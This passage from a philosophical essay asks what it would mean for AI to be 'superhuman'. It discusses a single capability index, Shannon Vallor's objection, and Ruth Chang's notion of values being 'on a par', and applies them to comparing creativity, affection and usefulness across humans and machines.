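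Ho and colleagues accept that a single number leaves things out. Some of Anthropic's models did better at programming than the index predicted and worse on a test with images, while some of Google's did the reverse. The weights are also partly accidental, since splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would about double its weight without changing the questions. Models that tie on the index can also differ a lot at office work.

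The scale could include people if they took the same tests, but the tests would also have to be hard enough. If a model and the best human both get everything right, the equation can't measure how far apart they are. Measuring how far a system is beyond people therefore requires problems that nobody can solve but whose answers somebody can check, and mathematics has plenty of these.

### More human or less

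Better tests wouldn't satisfy the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who argues in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* that "superhuman" should mean human but more so. Rockets can fly and cheetahs can outrun us, but we don't call them superhuman. In her view, Superman qualifies because he not only flies but also loves, grieves and doubts more intensely than we do.

Vallor thinks AI companies have changed the meaning of intelligence to suit their products. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. This leaves out playing with your child, which has no market price and isn't something you should try to finish as efficiently as possible.

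This isn't very convincing as an argument about the word "superhuman". People know what "superhuman at chess" means, and it doesn't imply that the program feels grief. Vallor also assumes that AI systems feel nothing, which some people consider an open question. But she is right that outperforming people at a long list of tasks isn't the same as surpassing them as people. If the list didn't include affection, a machine could outperform us on every task and still have no affection.

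### Mozart and Michelangelo

Creativity is hard to compare even between people. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Each was better in some respects, and neither seems to have been more creative overall.

Two things can sometimes be compared without a shared unit. In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, Chang says there may be no unit for both the value of a new car and the value of giving the money to Oxfam, but the gift could still be morally better. As with the stick and the billiard ball, the comparison needs a respect, which here is moral goodness. This supports comparing one capacity at a time, though we still can't say how Mozart and Michelangelo compare even after naming creativity as the respect.

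Chang's solution is that the two men are "on a par". In the Cherwell interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), she explains that one length must be greater than, less than or equal to another, but values can be related in this fourth way. Things on a par aren't equal, because slightly improving one needn't make it better than the other, as with the gentle father and the frank one.

She argues that Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable somehow. Mozart was obviously more creative than a hopeless sculptor. In a series of sculptors, each slightly more creative than the last and ending with Michelangelo, it would be odd if one slight improvement made a sculptor impossible to compare with Mozart. Elson (2014) objects in *Heaps and Chains* that this resembles a well-known bad argument that a heap of sand must always remain a heap because removing one grain never makes the difference. The objection is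 good, but the hopeless sculptor still shows that some comparisons between different arts are easy.

If Chang is right, a machine that composed slightly better than Mozart could be more creative than he was and still be only on a par with Michelangelo, in which case it would not be more creative than every human. A much larger improvement might put it ahead of Michelangelo too, just as Mozart is ahead of the hopeless sculptor, but nobody can say how large it would have to be.

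Rough measures help less with creativity than with intelligence. Psychologists can check intelligence tests against people's results at school and work, and Ho and colleagues could check their index against the length of tasks. A high score on a word-association test means little unless it predicts good novels or discoveries. Nobody can check that for a machine more creative than any human until it has produced some and people have had time to judge them. This is less of a problem in mathematics, where a proof settles part of the question at once.

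### Is the machine more loving?

To say that a machine dominates the best parent at affection, people have to know whether more or less of each part of affection is better. This is easy for patience but not for protectiveness, which can be excessive. A developer could score protectiveness by its distance from the right amount, but the right amount depends on the child, and parents disagree about it.

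A machine could avoid some of these difficulties by adapting. If one boy needs a gentle father and another needs a frank one, a machine that was gentle with the first and frank with the second might serve the two boys better than either father would. Nobody would have to decide whether gentleness or frankness matters more in general.

Other parts of affection conflict in a way that adapting can't fix. If both impartiality and devotion count, a machine that cares equally for everyone can't dominate a mother who puts her daughter first.

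A more basic doubt is whether the comparison makes sense at all. Chang distinguishes things that are hard to compare in some respect from things to which that respect doesn't apply. The number five is neither more nor less beautiful to listen to than a Mozart concerto, because numbers don't make a sound. If affection requires feeling and a machine feels nothing, asking whether the machine is more affectionate than a mother would be a similar mistake, because the machine would have no place on the scale, not even the lowest.

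People could still compare what the machine does. For example, a count of how often it snaps at a confused old man has a true zero, so we can say that a nurse who snaps at him ten times a week does so twice as often as one who snaps five times, but it doesn't follow that she is half as fond of him.

### Comparing one capacity with another

Elo points and readers' ratings have different units, so comparing them can't show whether AI is further beyond humans at chess than at writing. Ranks can't show this either, because a system that beats everyone at both tasks comes first in both.

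Standard deviations don't provide a common scale for "beyond human", because a standard deviation only measures how much people differ on a trait. If one person in a thousand has eleven fingers and everyone else has ten, the person with eleven is more than 30 standard deviations above average, but that doesn't make her more exceptional than Mozart. Similarly, a program that is ten standard deviations above the average person at chess and three at patience isn't necessarily more superhuman at chess.

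People can compare how useful two machines would be for a particular purpose without knowing which is further beyond human. A woman who needs help caring for her confused father would choose a machine slightly more patient than the best nurse over one rated 1,000 points above the world chess champion.
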